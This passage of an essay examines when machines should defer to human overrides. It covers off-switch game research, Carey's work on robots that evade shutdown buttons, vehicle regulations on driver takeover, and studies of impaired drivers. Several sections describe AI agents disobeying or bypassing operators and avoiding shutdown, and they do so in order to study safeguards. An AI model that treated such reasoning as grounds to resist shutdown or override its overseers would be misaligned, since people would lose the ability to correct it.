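The robot in the off-switch game starts with guesses about what the human wants, but the robot that Milli and colleagues study has to form its guesses from the human's orders. In each round she orders an action, and the robot then takes whichever action it estimates is best. She values actions by their features, which for supplier payments might include speed, fees and goodwill. She knows how much weight she gives each feature, but some of her orders don't match those weights. The robot estimates the weights from all her orders so far.

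With a correct model of the human, a robot that weighs her judgement does at least as well on average in every round as one that always obeys. The best possible robot is blindly obedient only if the human is perfectly rational. The robot that weighs her judgement has an advantage because it can compare each order with her earlier ones. If an operator has put goodwill ahead of small savings on thirty occasions, and at four in the morning orders the reverse, the robot can treat the last order as a slip. This is an appealing argument for letting a machine weigh a tired person's judgement, because the machine would be protecting her own settled wishes.

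In simulations with ten actions and ten features, the robot's advantage over blind obedience grew as it saw more orders, while its obedience fell until it followed only orders to take the best action. The more erratic the human, the more the robot eventually gained by disobeying, though this took longer because each order carried less information.

Milli and colleagues then tested robots that misjudged how error-prone the human was. This did no harm to a robot that used maximum likelihood, which picks the weights that make the human's past orders most probable. Assuming a different error level multiplies all the weights by the same factor, so the ranking of actions stays the same. The misjudgement can mislead the theoretically optimal robot, which also uses prior beliefs about the weights. The maximum likelihood result also assumes a constant level of error, so it may not hold for someone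 whose judgement varies, such as a person who is sometimes drunk.

Leaving out something the human cares about was more serious than including something irrelevant. A robot whose model of the human's preferences lacked a relevant feature obeyed less often than it should have, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model had irrelevant extra features made the safer error of obeying more often than it would have with a perfect model, and it still did better than one that always obeyed.

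A competent person can look incompetent to an agent whose model is missing a relevant feature. Suppose the operator halts the batch because of a disputed invoice, but the agent's model doesn't represent disputes. To the agent, she appears to be delaying payments for no reason, as an exhausted operator might. If it refused to halt on that basis, the mistake would come from the gap in its model, not from anything wrong with her.

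Milli and colleagues propose a safeguard in which the robot obeys a fixed number of orders at the start, ten in their simulation, and checks whether its model can explain each one on its own. If the model is sound, there should nearly always be some set of weights that makes a single sensible order the best choice. If there often isn't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. When features were missing, this robot did better than one without the safeguard, and it did just as well when they weren't. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

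### When the robot is too sure of itself

The worked example shows how much damage overconfidence can do. If the true probability of a bad batch is still 10% but the agent wrongly puts it at 1%, the agent values acting alone at 9.7 and waiting at 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so its threshold drops from about 18% to about 2%.

This agent would refuse an operator who errs only 3% of the time. When she says stop, the probability that she is right is 78%, but the agent calculates it as 25% and sends the payments. Waiting for her was actually worth 8.67, compared with 7 for acting alone.

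| Agent's estimate of a bad batch | Best it expects without her | What it expects from waiting | It defers if she errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (overconfident) | 9.7, by acting | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 2% |
| 10% (correct) | 7, by acting | 9 − 11*e* | 18% |
| 50% (underconfident) | 0, by switching off | 5 − 15*e* | 33% |

Making the agent as doubtful as possible isn't a good remedy either. An agent that puts the risk at 50% would defer to an operator who errs 30% of the time. Deferring to her is actually worth 5.7, while acting alone would have been worth 7. If she erred more than a third of the time, the agent would switch itself off and deliver nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same pattern in their simulations, where the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches what the evidence supports, and excess doubt reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to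 choose from.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can affect this kind of robot. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general model behind the off-switch game, a robot tries to maximise a human's reward without knowing exactly what that reward is. Carey's robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky option that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows the risky option's value. In one case out of ten, a wrong sign in the robot's code makes it calculate that value as either 2 or 54.

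The faulty robot is still uncertain, but its uncertainty doesn't help, because both of the values it considers are higher than 1. No order from the human can make it choose the safe option, and it ignores her if she tells it to shut down before the harm occurs. The fault coincides with the −50 outcome in 5% of games, which amounts to an average loss of 2.5 per game. Since nobody can win more than 2 in any game, the human loses on average whatever she does.

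Carey next hard-wires the robot to shut down on command. The human can now order the safe option, then order a shutdown if the robot disobeys. The human gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, an average of 0.9. This works only if the robot can't avoid the situation in which it would receive the command. When Carey lets the robot avoid the shutdown button, the faulty robot does so and the losses return. A large reward for shutting down also fails, because even a working robot then shuts down and produces nothing. Compensating the robot for what it loses by shutting down works if avoiding the button leaves it slightly worse off than facing it, but fails if avoiding the button brings even a trivial benefit.

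The safeguard in Milli and colleagues can also fail. Carey imagines a robot whose software records a better action and a worse one as the same action. During the trial period, the robot sees the human choose this action every time, and its model predicts her perfectly, so the robot passes its own test. Once free to decide, it performs the worse version every time. If the better version was shutting down, the robot could ignore shutdown commands forever.

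Carey accepts that the theorems about deference hold when the robot's model is correct. But people need an off switch mainly for when something in the system is wrong, so Carey calls the theorems "no substitute for a working shutdown button". A robot could avoid the problem in principle by being uncertain about everything that might matter, including its own code, but no computer could do that calculation in full. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. The robot would also need a slight incentive to keep the module in place. Carey thinks this is feasible within the same framework, so the objection is to making shutdown depend on the robot's estimates, not to uncertainty itself.

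### When the machine knows more than the person

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and find that a robot may do best to bypass a perfectly rational human.

In their example, a woman wants an assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the assistant doesn't. The assistant knows whether its code was written for the old or the new system, and she doesn't. The four combinations are equally likely, and neither can tell the other what they know. Running the code has these values, while not running it is worth 0:

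| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| New system | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running code, the human should refuse when she has the old system, because the code is worth −1 on average there, and agree when she has the new one. The average result is 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 7/4. She loses her veto over old code, which at worst fails harmlessly, but they gain the +3 she would have turned down. Garber and colleagues show that this is the only optimal arrangement.

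The woman in this example is sober, rested and reasoning perfectly, and the best policy still leaves her out of half the decisions. By the definitions used for fitness checks, a machine that denied her an override on these grounds would be making a false refusal. A machine that weighs judgement may exclude fit people who know less than it does, as well as unfit people. An agent that has read every invoice and email at the firm will know more than the operator about many things.

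If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision correctly, and always deferring would be worth 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an assistant loses nothing by always deferring if it can pass on everything it has observed. So a well-informed machine can explain what it knows instead of refusing. The payments agent could tell the operator that three invoices are due at midnight and then let her decide, though a car travelling at 100 km/h would have much less time to explain.

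However, a partial improvement in the woman's knowledge or in communication can lead the assistant to ask her less often. Consider a variant with three versions of the operating system. When she knows only roughly which version she has, the assistant always asks her. If she learns the exact version, the best joint policy has the assistant ask less often, because her better knowledge lets the two divide the work in a new way that gives better results. Letting the assistant send a few more messages can have the same effect. These examples are artificial, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice. The researchers also assume that asking is free and that the assistant and the woman share the same goals and interact only once.

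### Where the uncertainty comes from

A robot built from real machine-learning software needs a source for its uncertainty. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models a human who sends the robot some of her preferences, such as which of two risotto recipes she likes better. The robot uses them to estimate how much she values each option, then decides whether to act, do nothing or defer to her. Her choices are noisy, and she may pick the wrong option when she values two almost equally.

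They consider it unrealistic to represent an irrational person as someone who aims for the worst outcome, as Wängberg and colleagues do. They assume a more ordinary kind of error instead and prove that a robot with no uncertainty never does best by deferring to a human who sometimes errs. The proof assumes only that the robot is certain, so it also applies when the robot is wrong.

In 1,000 simulations, a robot learned from 30 noisy preferences. One version computed only a single best estimate of the human's values, as an ordinary neural network would, and never deferred. Three other versions kept a measure of their own uncertainty, using approximations of differing quality, and all three sometimes deferred. Having some measure of uncertainty mattered much more than the quality of the approximation.

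Benavoli and colleagues also show that a robot defers less if it is penalised for asking, and that a robot with no uncertainty will then bypass even a perfectly rational human. They advise people who value the off switch not to penalise a system for consulting them, though an operator irritated by constant questions might find this hard to follow.

Their sequel, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), describes another way a system could wrongly judge a person unfit. Developers often train language models by having people choose the better of two answers, with no option to say that the answers can't be compared. Someone forced to choose between incomparable answers may pick one today and the other tomorrow. A system learning from those choices would treat the reversals as errors and give that person's judgement less weight, even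 though the judgement was sound and the question was badly designed.

For shutdown itself, the sequel proposes giving the shutdown instruction strict priority over the task instead of relying on the machine's uncertainty. No gain on the task could then justify evading shutdown. This is close to the unconditional designs, such as Nayebi's, in which deference outweighs everything else. The machine could still use its uncertainty to decide when to consult people about the task.

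Benavoli and colleagues also concede that their model gives the robot and the human the same starting beliefs, which is unlikely in practice. A machine's uncertainty is a reason to defer only if it is well founded. To give the operator's command its proper weight, the payments agent has to allow for whatever she has noticed, assign it roughly the right probability, and judge her reliability roughly correctly. Carey's faulty robot was also uncertain, but its uncertainty didn't include the possibility the human was trying to warn it about.

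## The case for checking fitness before handing over control

Engineers who design cars and factory machines decide beforehand which controls anyone may use and which require the person to be in a certain condition. The machine applies those rules and rarely has to estimate whether the person at the controls is right. In the safety engineers' version of this approach, nearly anyone may stop the machine, but only a fit person may take control of it.

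The reason is that steering demands more of a person than stopping does. If the drunk man stops his automated car for no good reason, he usually just loses some time at the roadside. He won't be fit to steer it until the morning.

A fixed rule also avoids some of the problems with the other two positions. A machine that never calculates whether its overseer is right can't fail in the way Carey's faulty robot did. Perez's objection about interpretation is weaker if engineers set the threshold and an outside body tests it before anyone buys the machine.

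### Emergency stops and enabling switches

Factory machinery shows the division most clearly. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, requires the stop function to be available at all times and to take priority over everything else the machine is doing. The button must be within reach of the operator and others who might need it, and a single action must be enough to trigger the stop, which rules out requiring a password first.

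Restarting a machine is harder than stopping it. The stop button stays down once pressed, and a person has to release it by hand. Releasing it must not set the machine moving, because starting requires a separate command. The machine's designers, not the person who presses the button, choose how it halts. They may have it cut the power at once, or brake under power and then cut it, since some heavy moving parts stop sooner with the motor's help.

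A person taking control of a dangerous machine at close range needs a different device. A technician who teaches a robot arm its movements may have to stand inside the safety fence while the arm is powered. The handheld control unit has a three-position enabling switch, and the arm can move only while the technician holds it in the middle position. The robot safety standard ISO 10218 also limits the arm to 250 mm per second in the slow mode meant for this work.

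The arm stops if the technician lets go of the switch. It also stops if the technician clenches it, because a frightened person may grip harder instead of letting go. After a clench, the technician has to release the switch completely, not just ease back to the middle position, before the arm can move again.

An enabling switch is a crude fitness check that runs continuously. It detects when a technician faints or panics, but a drunk technician with a steady grip would pass. Its designers can make it very sensitive because a false alarm only halts a slow-moving arm, whereas a car on a motorway has no equally harmless way to respond.

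Similar rules would suit the payments agent. Anyone on the operator's team could halt it with one command. Her later order, to send the remaining money to a new account, amounts to a restart with different instructions, so the firm could require a colleague's approval for any new payee. This rule would apply whether or not she was tired, so nobody would need to measure her fatigue.

### What Regulation 157 lets a driver do

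Simpler driver assistance disengages as soon as the driver asks, according to Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*. The driver is supposed to be watching the road already. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, covers cars that do all the driving on motorways at up to 130 km/h, so their drivers may have been looking at something else for half an hour. Under its 01 series, in force since January 2023, the result of an override depends on which control the driver uses.

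| What the driver does | What the car does | Does the driver's attentiveness matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Steers against the system | Yields once the force and duration pass a threshold | Yes, it changes the threshold |
| Takes hold of the wheel after a handover request | Ends automation if it confirms that the driver is attentive | Yes |
| Brakes harder than the system, hands off the wheel | Slows down, keeps steering and asks the driver to take over | No |
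| Brakes harder than the system while holding the wheel | Ends automation | No |
| Uses the off switch while holding the wheel | Ends automation | No |
| Does something that would cause an imminent collision | May weaken or ignore the input | No |
| Tries to end automation during an emergency manoeuvre | May wait until the danger has passed | No |

Manufacturers choose the steering threshold and have to justify it to the technical body that assesses the car. The regulation requires the threshold to vary with the driver's attentiveness but doesn't specify the direction. Presumably an inattentive driver has to push harder or for longer, but a determined one can still do that.

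The check is stricter once the car has requested a handover or has begun to stop by itself because nobody responded. Merely taking hold of the wheel then ends automation only if the car confirms that the driver is attentive. This guards against a driver who wakes to an alarm and grabs the wheel by reflex.

Braking involves no such test. Suppose the drunk man presses the brake pedal with his hands in his lap. If he presses so firmly that it can't be accidental, the car prompts him to take over while it continues to steer. If he does nothing more, after at least ten seconds it begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, stopping in the safest place it can reach. It is designed to brake no harder than 4 m/s², and at that rate a car travelling at 100 km/h needs about seven seconds and just under 100 metres to stop. The hazard lights come on, and the car doesn't move off again without manual input. This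 comes close to a rule that anyone in the driver's seat may stop the car.

But if the driver has a hand on the wheel when he brakes, automation ends and he takes over the driving. The off switch has the same effect. It must have some protection against accidental use, and the car must make sure that the driver has control of the steering, but it doesn't have to check where he is looking. A driver who finds the wheel stiff can therefore use the switch instead. Regulation 157 makes it harder for an unfit person to take control by accident, but does little to stop one who is determined to take it.

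The regulation lets the car limit a driver's control even when the driver is sober. The car may suppress an input that would cause a crash and may delay deactivation during an emergency manoeuvre. These provisions conflict with the regulation's introduction, which takes the unconditional position that there is "always the possibility for the driver to override the system, at any time". Britain's proposal to replace "override" with "deactivate" in that sentence wouldn't remove the conflict, because the car may delay deactivation.

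### What the car can see

The attentiveness test requires only one of three signs: eyes mainly on the road ahead, eyes on the mirrors, or head movements directed mainly towards the driving task. Manufacturers can use other, equally safe signs. None of the three shows whether the driver has been drinking. A drunk driver who stares at the road passes, and he may be staring because he is drunk and trying to concentrate.

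The car separately checks, throughout the journey, whether the driver is available to take over. It must have detected at least two signs of this in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. If it hasn't, it gives a warning, and within 15 seconds it prompts the driver to take over. Unless there is a severe fault, it must then wait at least ten more seconds before starting its minimum risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a stop. A driver who falls asleep could travel for most of a minute, or about 1.5 km at 100 km/h, before the manoeuvre starts.

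A self-driving car sounds an alarm to get a man who was asleep a moment ago to drive. If he opens his eyes, looks at the road and takes the wheel, he passes the attentiveness test and the car hands over control. The test can show that he is looking at the road, but not that he understands what he sees.

Engineers working on less automated cars use similar categories. The technical specification *Road vehicles — Driver readiness and intervention management* (iTeh Standards, 2025) covers systems that the driver must supervise constantly. It divides driver readiness into availability, engagement in the driving task and intention to intervene. The drunk man who grabs the wheel is engaged and intends to intervene. To detect that he is drunk, the car would need a different kind of sensor, which would make its own errors.

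### The 2026 regulations

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that on 24 June 2026 the UN forum that writes vehicle rules adopted a framework for automated driving in general. The framework consists of two texts with the same technical requirements. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for countries to build into their own systems, and these countries include the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

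Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. UN News (2026) reported in June that it would take effect in about a month, but the United Nations' formal notice (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object, so the regulation can't take effect before the end of January 2027. It will fail if more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object. The global regulation already exists, but each country has to go through its own process before any of it applies there, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator.

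Both texts distinguish driving features that need a person on call from features that don't. With the first kind, the car must check that the person is ready before it hands over control, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT. If nobody is ready, or the person doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a safe stop, which the new framework calls a "mitigated risk condition".

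The signs of readiness are again physical. A user taking over has to be "suitably engaged", and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a list of late corrections to the draft, refers to gaze directed at the area relevant to driving. The adopted text also appears to require contact with the steering wheel, since a later proposal would replace that requirement. A drunk driver could easily meet both requirements by watching the road and holding the wheel.

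Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, proposed a set of changes in October 2026. They worry that the adopted text could be misread as obliging a driverless car to begin handing over control whenever a user asks. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, their amendment would have the car begin only if it could assess the user as available to drive. In their explanatory paper, they add that the car must respond to requests to deactivate, which is consistent with the amendment only if refusing counts as a response.

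They also want the handover to be gradual. The car would give up control as the user took it, keep the vehicle safe until the process was complete, and be able to take back full control if the user wasn't driving safely. If time ran out and the user wasn't suitably engaged, the car would cancel the handover. It would then have to make a safe stop if it had requested the handover itself, but could carry on driving if the user had requested it. It would also have to tell the user promptly that it had ended the process, and why.

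If the drunk man were slumped sideways in his seat and asked to drive, the car would refuse under the proposed rules, explain why and continue to his house. These rules nearly match the safety engineers' position on taking control. They are much stricter than Regulation 157, under which he could end automation with the off switch as long as he was holding the wheel.

The same group would also tighten the meaning of "suitably engaged". The user would have to be in a physical position to operate the controls and to have responded appropriately to the transfer of control, but would be allowed to look at several relevant areas instead of just one. The response requirement is the most promising, because it tests what people do instead of how they appear. A drunk man who stares ahead while the car drifts towards the next lane might fail this test while the car still has enough control to correct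 the drift. But a few seconds of steady steering on a straight, empty road wouldn't show that he could manage the next bend.

These are proposals, and the adopted text stands until governments agree to change it. The working group expects at least two rounds of amendments, according to its mandate, which GlobalAutoRegs also lists.

China's mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721:2026, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027, differs on one point. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, a Level 3 car that is stopping itself because the person on call failed to take over must not prohibit that person from intervening. This sounds closer to an unconditional right to take over, although a manufacturer might argue that a brief attentiveness check delays the intervention without prohibiting it.

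### Locked controls and drunk owners

Some researchers want to stop drunk people from taking control of a self-driving car at all. In *These Self-Driving Cars Won't Let Drunk Drivers Take Control*, Robitzki reports on a European project whose members include Anna Anund of the Swedish National Road and Transport Research Institute. They propose using a built-in breathalyser or eye tracker to detect unfit drivers. The car would then finish the journey itself or turn on its hazard lights and pull over. Robitzki describes the work as largely conceptual, with adoption left to manufacturers.

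To finish the journey with its controls locked, a car must be able to drive the whole way without help. A Level 3 car may need its user to take over at any moment, so locking the controls would leave it without a backup driver, and the only sensible option is to pull over. A more automated car could keep the man's wheel locked for the whole journey and still let him choose a destination or order a stop.

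Manufacturers could go further and take the controls away. *My Car Is My Designated Driver* (Carson, 2021) describes a Ford patent for a car with a removable steering wheel and pedals. Without a brake pedal, though, the occupant would need another way to stop the car to keep the override that safety engineers want everybody to have.

The owner's legal position depends on how courts understand control. Alabama law bars an impaired person from driving a vehicle or being in "actual physical control" of one. Carson thinks the occupant of a fully automated car is probably not driving it but could well be in control of it. Alabama courts look at all the circumstances, including the person's power to determine how the vehicle moves and what it is used for. They have even found that a person was in control while sitting behind the wheel of a broken-down car that another vehicle was towing along a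 public road.

A locked wheel would help the drunk man's defence, because he couldn't steer, whereas a person in a towed car may be able to. But he chose the destination and can still order the car to stop. If a court treated either as control, he could be convicted despite the lock. Treating the power to stop the car as control would also give manufacturers a reason to leave out the stop button to protect their customers from prosecution, even though the law is meant to make roads safer.

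Carson wants the state to exempt the occupants of fully automated private cars from drink-driving liability. The law exists to keep impaired drivers off the road, and these occupants do none of the driving. The exemption would remove the legal risk of having a stop button. Carson is concerned with Level 5 cars, which probably won't have a steering wheel. For a car that still has one, lawmakers could grant the exemption only while the wheel is locked, which would give drunk owners a reason to accept the lock. The exemption wouldn't help the owner of a Level 3 car, who has to be ready to drive.

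A sober person elsewhere may also be able to take over. A British paper from October 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, distinguishes remote driving, in which a distant person drives the car, from remote assistance, in which the person supplies information and the car keeps driving. A remote driver has to be fit too. Carson notes that under Alabama's law on automated commercial lorries, a drunk remote driver could face charges in the state without having entered it.

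### When the rules miss a case

The obvious objection is that nobody can write rules for everything that might happen. Suppose smoke from a forest fire blinds the car's sensors, and it stops on an empty road with the drunk man inside and the fire approaching. Driving drunk at 20 km/h would be much less dangerous than staying. He could drive away if he had an unconditional right to override the car, or if the car took into account both his judgement and the fire, but a simple rule against drunk drivers would keep him there.

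Supporters of fixed rules can reply that a rule doesn't have to foresee an event to handle it tolerably. When something happens that a car's designers didn't foresee, slowing down and stopping is usually reasonable, and the occupant can order it without explaining why. This reply covers a strange noise, an odd smell or a passenger who feels ill, but it doesn't cover the fire, because the car has already stopped.

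The designers would need an exception for that case. They might release the lock once the car has stopped and can't continue by itself, or let anyone drive at walking pace. Either exception would also let some drunk people drive when there is no fire, so somebody has to decide which error is worse. The engineers think people should make that decision in advance, when they have accident records and time to argue about it. If the rule fails, people can also correct it and then update every car on the road.

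However, the rules are less fixed than this suggests. Regulation 185 relies more on a manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring of cars in use than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is safe enough. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and an authority or a designated assessor reviews the case.

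This approach is better for handling unforeseen situations, because manufacturers have to keep looking for them after the cars are on sale. But two manufacturers could argue for different thresholds and both win approval, so someone who hires an unfamiliar car might not know how hard to pull on the wheel in an emergency.

In its paper for the October meeting, Japan warns that investigators may struggle to establish why a car acted as it did if it runs newer driving software, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. If such a model also judged the driver's fitness, the people who had approved the car would no longer know exactly what rule it applied. To keep humans in control of that rule, designers would have to keep the fitness check separate from the driving model, as with Carey's shutdown module.

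The rule is still wrong in some cases, such as when only the drunk man has seen a lorry coming the wrong way. Regulation 157 requires the car to have a strategy for an oncoming vehicle in its lane, but the strategy doesn't help if the sensors miss the lorry. The man can brake, which would make the collision less violent, but he could avoid it only by steering, which the lock prevents. Safety engineers who support the lock have to accept that it will occasionally kill someone this way, and argue that far more people would die if drunk occupants could take the wheel whenever they thought they had a reason to.

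## How well people do when they take over

Safety engineers who would stop a drunk man from taking over a self-driving car expect him to cause more crashes than he prevents. Whether they are right depends on how his driving compares with what the car would have done in the same situation. Researchers have often measured how people drive after taking over, but have rarely made that comparison.

Most of the experiments involve a Level 3 car that reaches a limit, such as a blocked lane, and prompts its user to drive. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews this research under three headings: takeover time (how long the person needs to resume driving), time budget (how long the car allows) and takeover performance (how well the takeover goes). Takeover time hardly applies to the man who grabs the wheel because he thinks the car has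 missed his exit, since the car didn't prompt him to drive. The experiments are useful in his case mainly because they show how well people drive after taking over.

### Alcohol

There is plenty of research on drunk driving, but very little of it tests how well drunk people take over from an automated car. In *Investigating the Effects of Alcohol Consumption on Manual and Automated Driving*, Dong, Lee and colleagues (2024) reviewed 53 experiments they found in a 2021 search. They class two as concerning automated driving, and only one of these tested a handover from a Level 3 car.

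*Effect of different alcohol levels on take-over performance in conditionally automated driving* (Wiedemann, Naujoks and colleagues, 2018) tested 36 drivers in a realistic simulator. It compared a placebo with blood alcohol levels of 0.05% and 0.08%. The higher level is the legal limit in most American states. The drivers did a simple distracting task until the car signalled them to take over, in seven situations, including one with a pedestrian crossing the road. At 0.08%, they took longer to resume driving and controlled their speed and steering less well. At 0.05%, they did slightly worse on a few measures, but the differences were too small to rule out chance.

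The very drunk man's blood alcohol is presumably well above 0.08%, which is outside the range tested. Studies of ordinary driving suggest he would do worse still. According to Dong and colleagues, reaction times rise steadily with blood alcohol, and steering errors increase at levels as low as 0.02%. Drunk drivers also misjudge their speed and steer too sharply when a hazard appears. They look at fewer things for longer, so they may well pass a gaze test.

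Drunk drivers also tend to underestimate how drunk they are. This matters more for an override than for a handover the car requests, because in an override the driver alone decides whether to take the wheel.

Alcohol impairs experienced drivers and frequent drinkers less than other people. In one of the reviewed experiments, people who had trained on the driving task while drunk performed about as well as sober drivers. Blood alcohol is therefore only a rough guide to how well a particular person will drive.

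### Waking up at the wheel

People who have just woken up suffer from sleep inertia, a period of grogginess that can last up to half an hour. In *Sleep inertia in automated driving*, Wörle, Metz and Baumann (2021) let 31 people fall asleep in a simulator, used brain recordings to confirm that they were in stable sleep, and then woke them to drive. Fifteen seconds after waking, the drivers made more errors than they had when alert. For about three minutes, they were much worse at staying in their lane.

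*Resync* (2021), which summarises two of Wörle's experiments, reports a delay of about three seconds in drivers' reactions after sleep. At 100 km/h, a car covers 83 metres in that time. It also gives 60 seconds as probably enough for a takeover. This seems to conflict with three minutes of poor lane keeping, unless "enough" only means enough time to take the controls and avoid an immediate crash.

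A man who wakes to the alarm can therefore pass Regulation 157's attentiveness test while he is close to his worst.

One possible remedy is to limit people to short naps. Pilots who nap in flight sleep for less than 40 minutes to avoid falling into deep sleep. To test whether this would work in cars, Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic naps in automated driving*, woke 24 people after 20, 40 or 60 minutes and had them drive through a simulated town. Longer naps slowed takeovers but didn't increase driving errors. Errors depended on how deeply the person had slept, and a driver who is short of sleep can reach deep sleep quickly. *Are Drivers Allowed to Sleep?* (2023), an experiment with 13 people, also found that short naps don't reliably prevent grogginess.

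In a second paper on the same 24 people, *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025) found that people woken from the deeper stages of sleep had raised heart rates while their brains still showed the slow waves typical of sleep. The researchers suspect that the stress of having to drive raised the drivers' heart rates. A car that used the driver's pulse to measure alertness could easily mistake a drowsy driver for an alert one.

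These drivers had been told to sleep no more than four hours the night before, so the results mix grogginess with ordinary lack of sleep. They also had an easy handover, with 30 seconds to respond on a straight country road without traffic.

In *From Sleep Mode to Drive Mode* (2025), nine people made 33 simulated drives and took over after a nap whenever they felt ready. They needed a minute and a half on average, and about three and a half minutes at most. *The Potential of Napping in Automated Driving* (2026) surveyed 280 people. About 42% intended to sleep if their car could drive itself, and the median guess was that they would be fit to drive five minutes after waking.

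| Time since waking | What the researchers found | Distance covered at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | More driving errors than when alert (Wörle and colleagues) | 0.4 km |
| 1.5 minutes | Average time to take over without pressure (*From Sleep Mode to Drive Mode*) | 2.5 km |
| 3 minutes | Lane keeping has largely recovered (Wörle and colleagues) | 5 km |
| 5 minutes | Median guess at when one would be fit (*The Potential of Napping in Automated Driving*) | 8 km |
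| 10 minutes | Speed still less steady than when alert (Wörle and colleagues) | 17 km |

So people seem to feel ready before their driving has fully recovered, though their guesses about themselves are not far off.

Wörle, Metz and colleagues, in *Differential effects of driver sleepiness and sleep inertia on driving behavior*, compared ten minutes of simulated driving by people who had just woken from a nap and by people who were fighting sleep. Both groups wandered in their lane at first. The people who had napped soon improved, and they drove more slowly in the meantime. The sleepy drivers neither improved nor slowed down. A car that delays the handover for a few minutes would therefore help a driver who has just woken up, but not one who has been awake for two days.

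### Awake but not watching

Distraction is a milder problem. In *Distraction Becomes Engagement in Automated Driving*, Miller, Sun and colleagues had 48 students read, watch a film or supervise the car in blocks of eight and a half minutes. The car then gave them five seconds' notice that it would hand over control, shortly before a hazard such as a pedestrian walking into the road. By the third block, students who had been supervising took over in 3.7 seconds on average, compared with 4.7 for those who had been reading and 4.8 for those who had been watching the film. The car handed over after five seconds whether or not they had responded, so the experiment couldn't record slower responses.

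The extra second did not measurably change how quickly the students reacted to the hazard. Two of the 48 hit the pedestrian. Their alertness depended much more on what they had been doing. In the third block, 13 of the 16 who were supervising yawned repeatedly or closed their eyes for more than five seconds, compared with 3 of the 32 who were reading or watching the film.

That result is discouraging for any design that relies on a person to watch the machine and override it when necessary. *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* reports the same effect in people who had kept to their usual sleep schedules. Supervising an automated car made them sleepier and slower to react than driving by hand did, and more of them fell asleep without meaning to. Giving people something else to do reduces drowsiness but also leads to slower braking after the handover, according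 to *Exploring the effect of driver drowsiness on takeover performance during automated driving*, a review of 29 studies.

The length of the drive may matter less than one would expect. In *From partial and high automation to manual driving*, Naujoks, Höfling and colleagues (2018) let 64 people use their own phones during automated drives of one or two hours, and found that the longer drive made no difference to how well they took over.

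Even a sober person who has been watching the road drives differently just after taking over from automation. In *Engaging with Highly Automated Driving*, Louw, Merat and Jamson had 16 young drivers follow another car at 108 km/h. After a minute, that car changed lanes to reveal a stationary vehicle six and a half seconds ahead. The drivers began to steer later and swerved harder after a minute of automation than after driving by hand, whether they had been watching the road or reading, though none of them hit the vehicle.

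### What a simulator leaves out

None of these simulator experiments can provide a crash rate for real roads. Participants know they can't get hurt, which may make them careless. They also know that a takeover is coming, whereas a real driver may have gone months without one, so they may react faster than usual. The samples are small, and the participants are often young. Repeated trials also teach people what to expect, as Louw and colleagues concede about their own experiment.

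For overrides, the bigger gap is that these experiments rarely compare the person with the car. In nearly all of them, the car asks for help and then stops driving, so the researchers compare an impaired person with an alert one. When the drunk man grabs the wheel, the car would otherwise have kept driving. He may react a second slower than a sober driver, but if he has seen a danger that the car has missed, he may still be the better driver for the next few seconds. Likewise, a sober person can make things worse by taking over from a car that has the situation under control.

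### Two crashes in Waymo's test cars

The second possibility seems to have happened in October 2018. According to a collision report by the self-driving car company Waymo (2018), one of its cars was driving itself at about 34 km/h along El Camino Real in Mountain View, California, when a car on the left began to move into the Waymo car's lane to get around a truck. The test driver took control and started to move into the lane on the right. A motorcyclist travelling at about 45 km/h had just entered that lane to overtake, and collided with the rear corner of the Waymo car. The motorcyclist reported injuries.

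Waymo also wrote in *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) that the driver intervened because the car on the left had moved over abruptly. After every takeover by a test driver, the company simulates what its software would have done. The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Spins Tragedy Into Triumph for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) quotes Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, as saying that the software would have avoided the collision. He said that while the driver concentrated on the car ahead, the system was tracking everything around it, including the motorcyclist.

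The claim is plausible because the danger was behind the car, an area the sensors monitor constantly but a person has to check in a mirror. Waymo does have an obvious interest in this answer, though, and a simulation has to assume how the other driver would have behaved if the Waymo car had stayed in its lane. The Truth About Cars was openly sceptical.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that the driver was unfit, so a fitness check would presumably have allowed the takeover. A check for immediate harm might have prevented the crash by resisting a lane change into the path of a motorcycle that the car had already detected.

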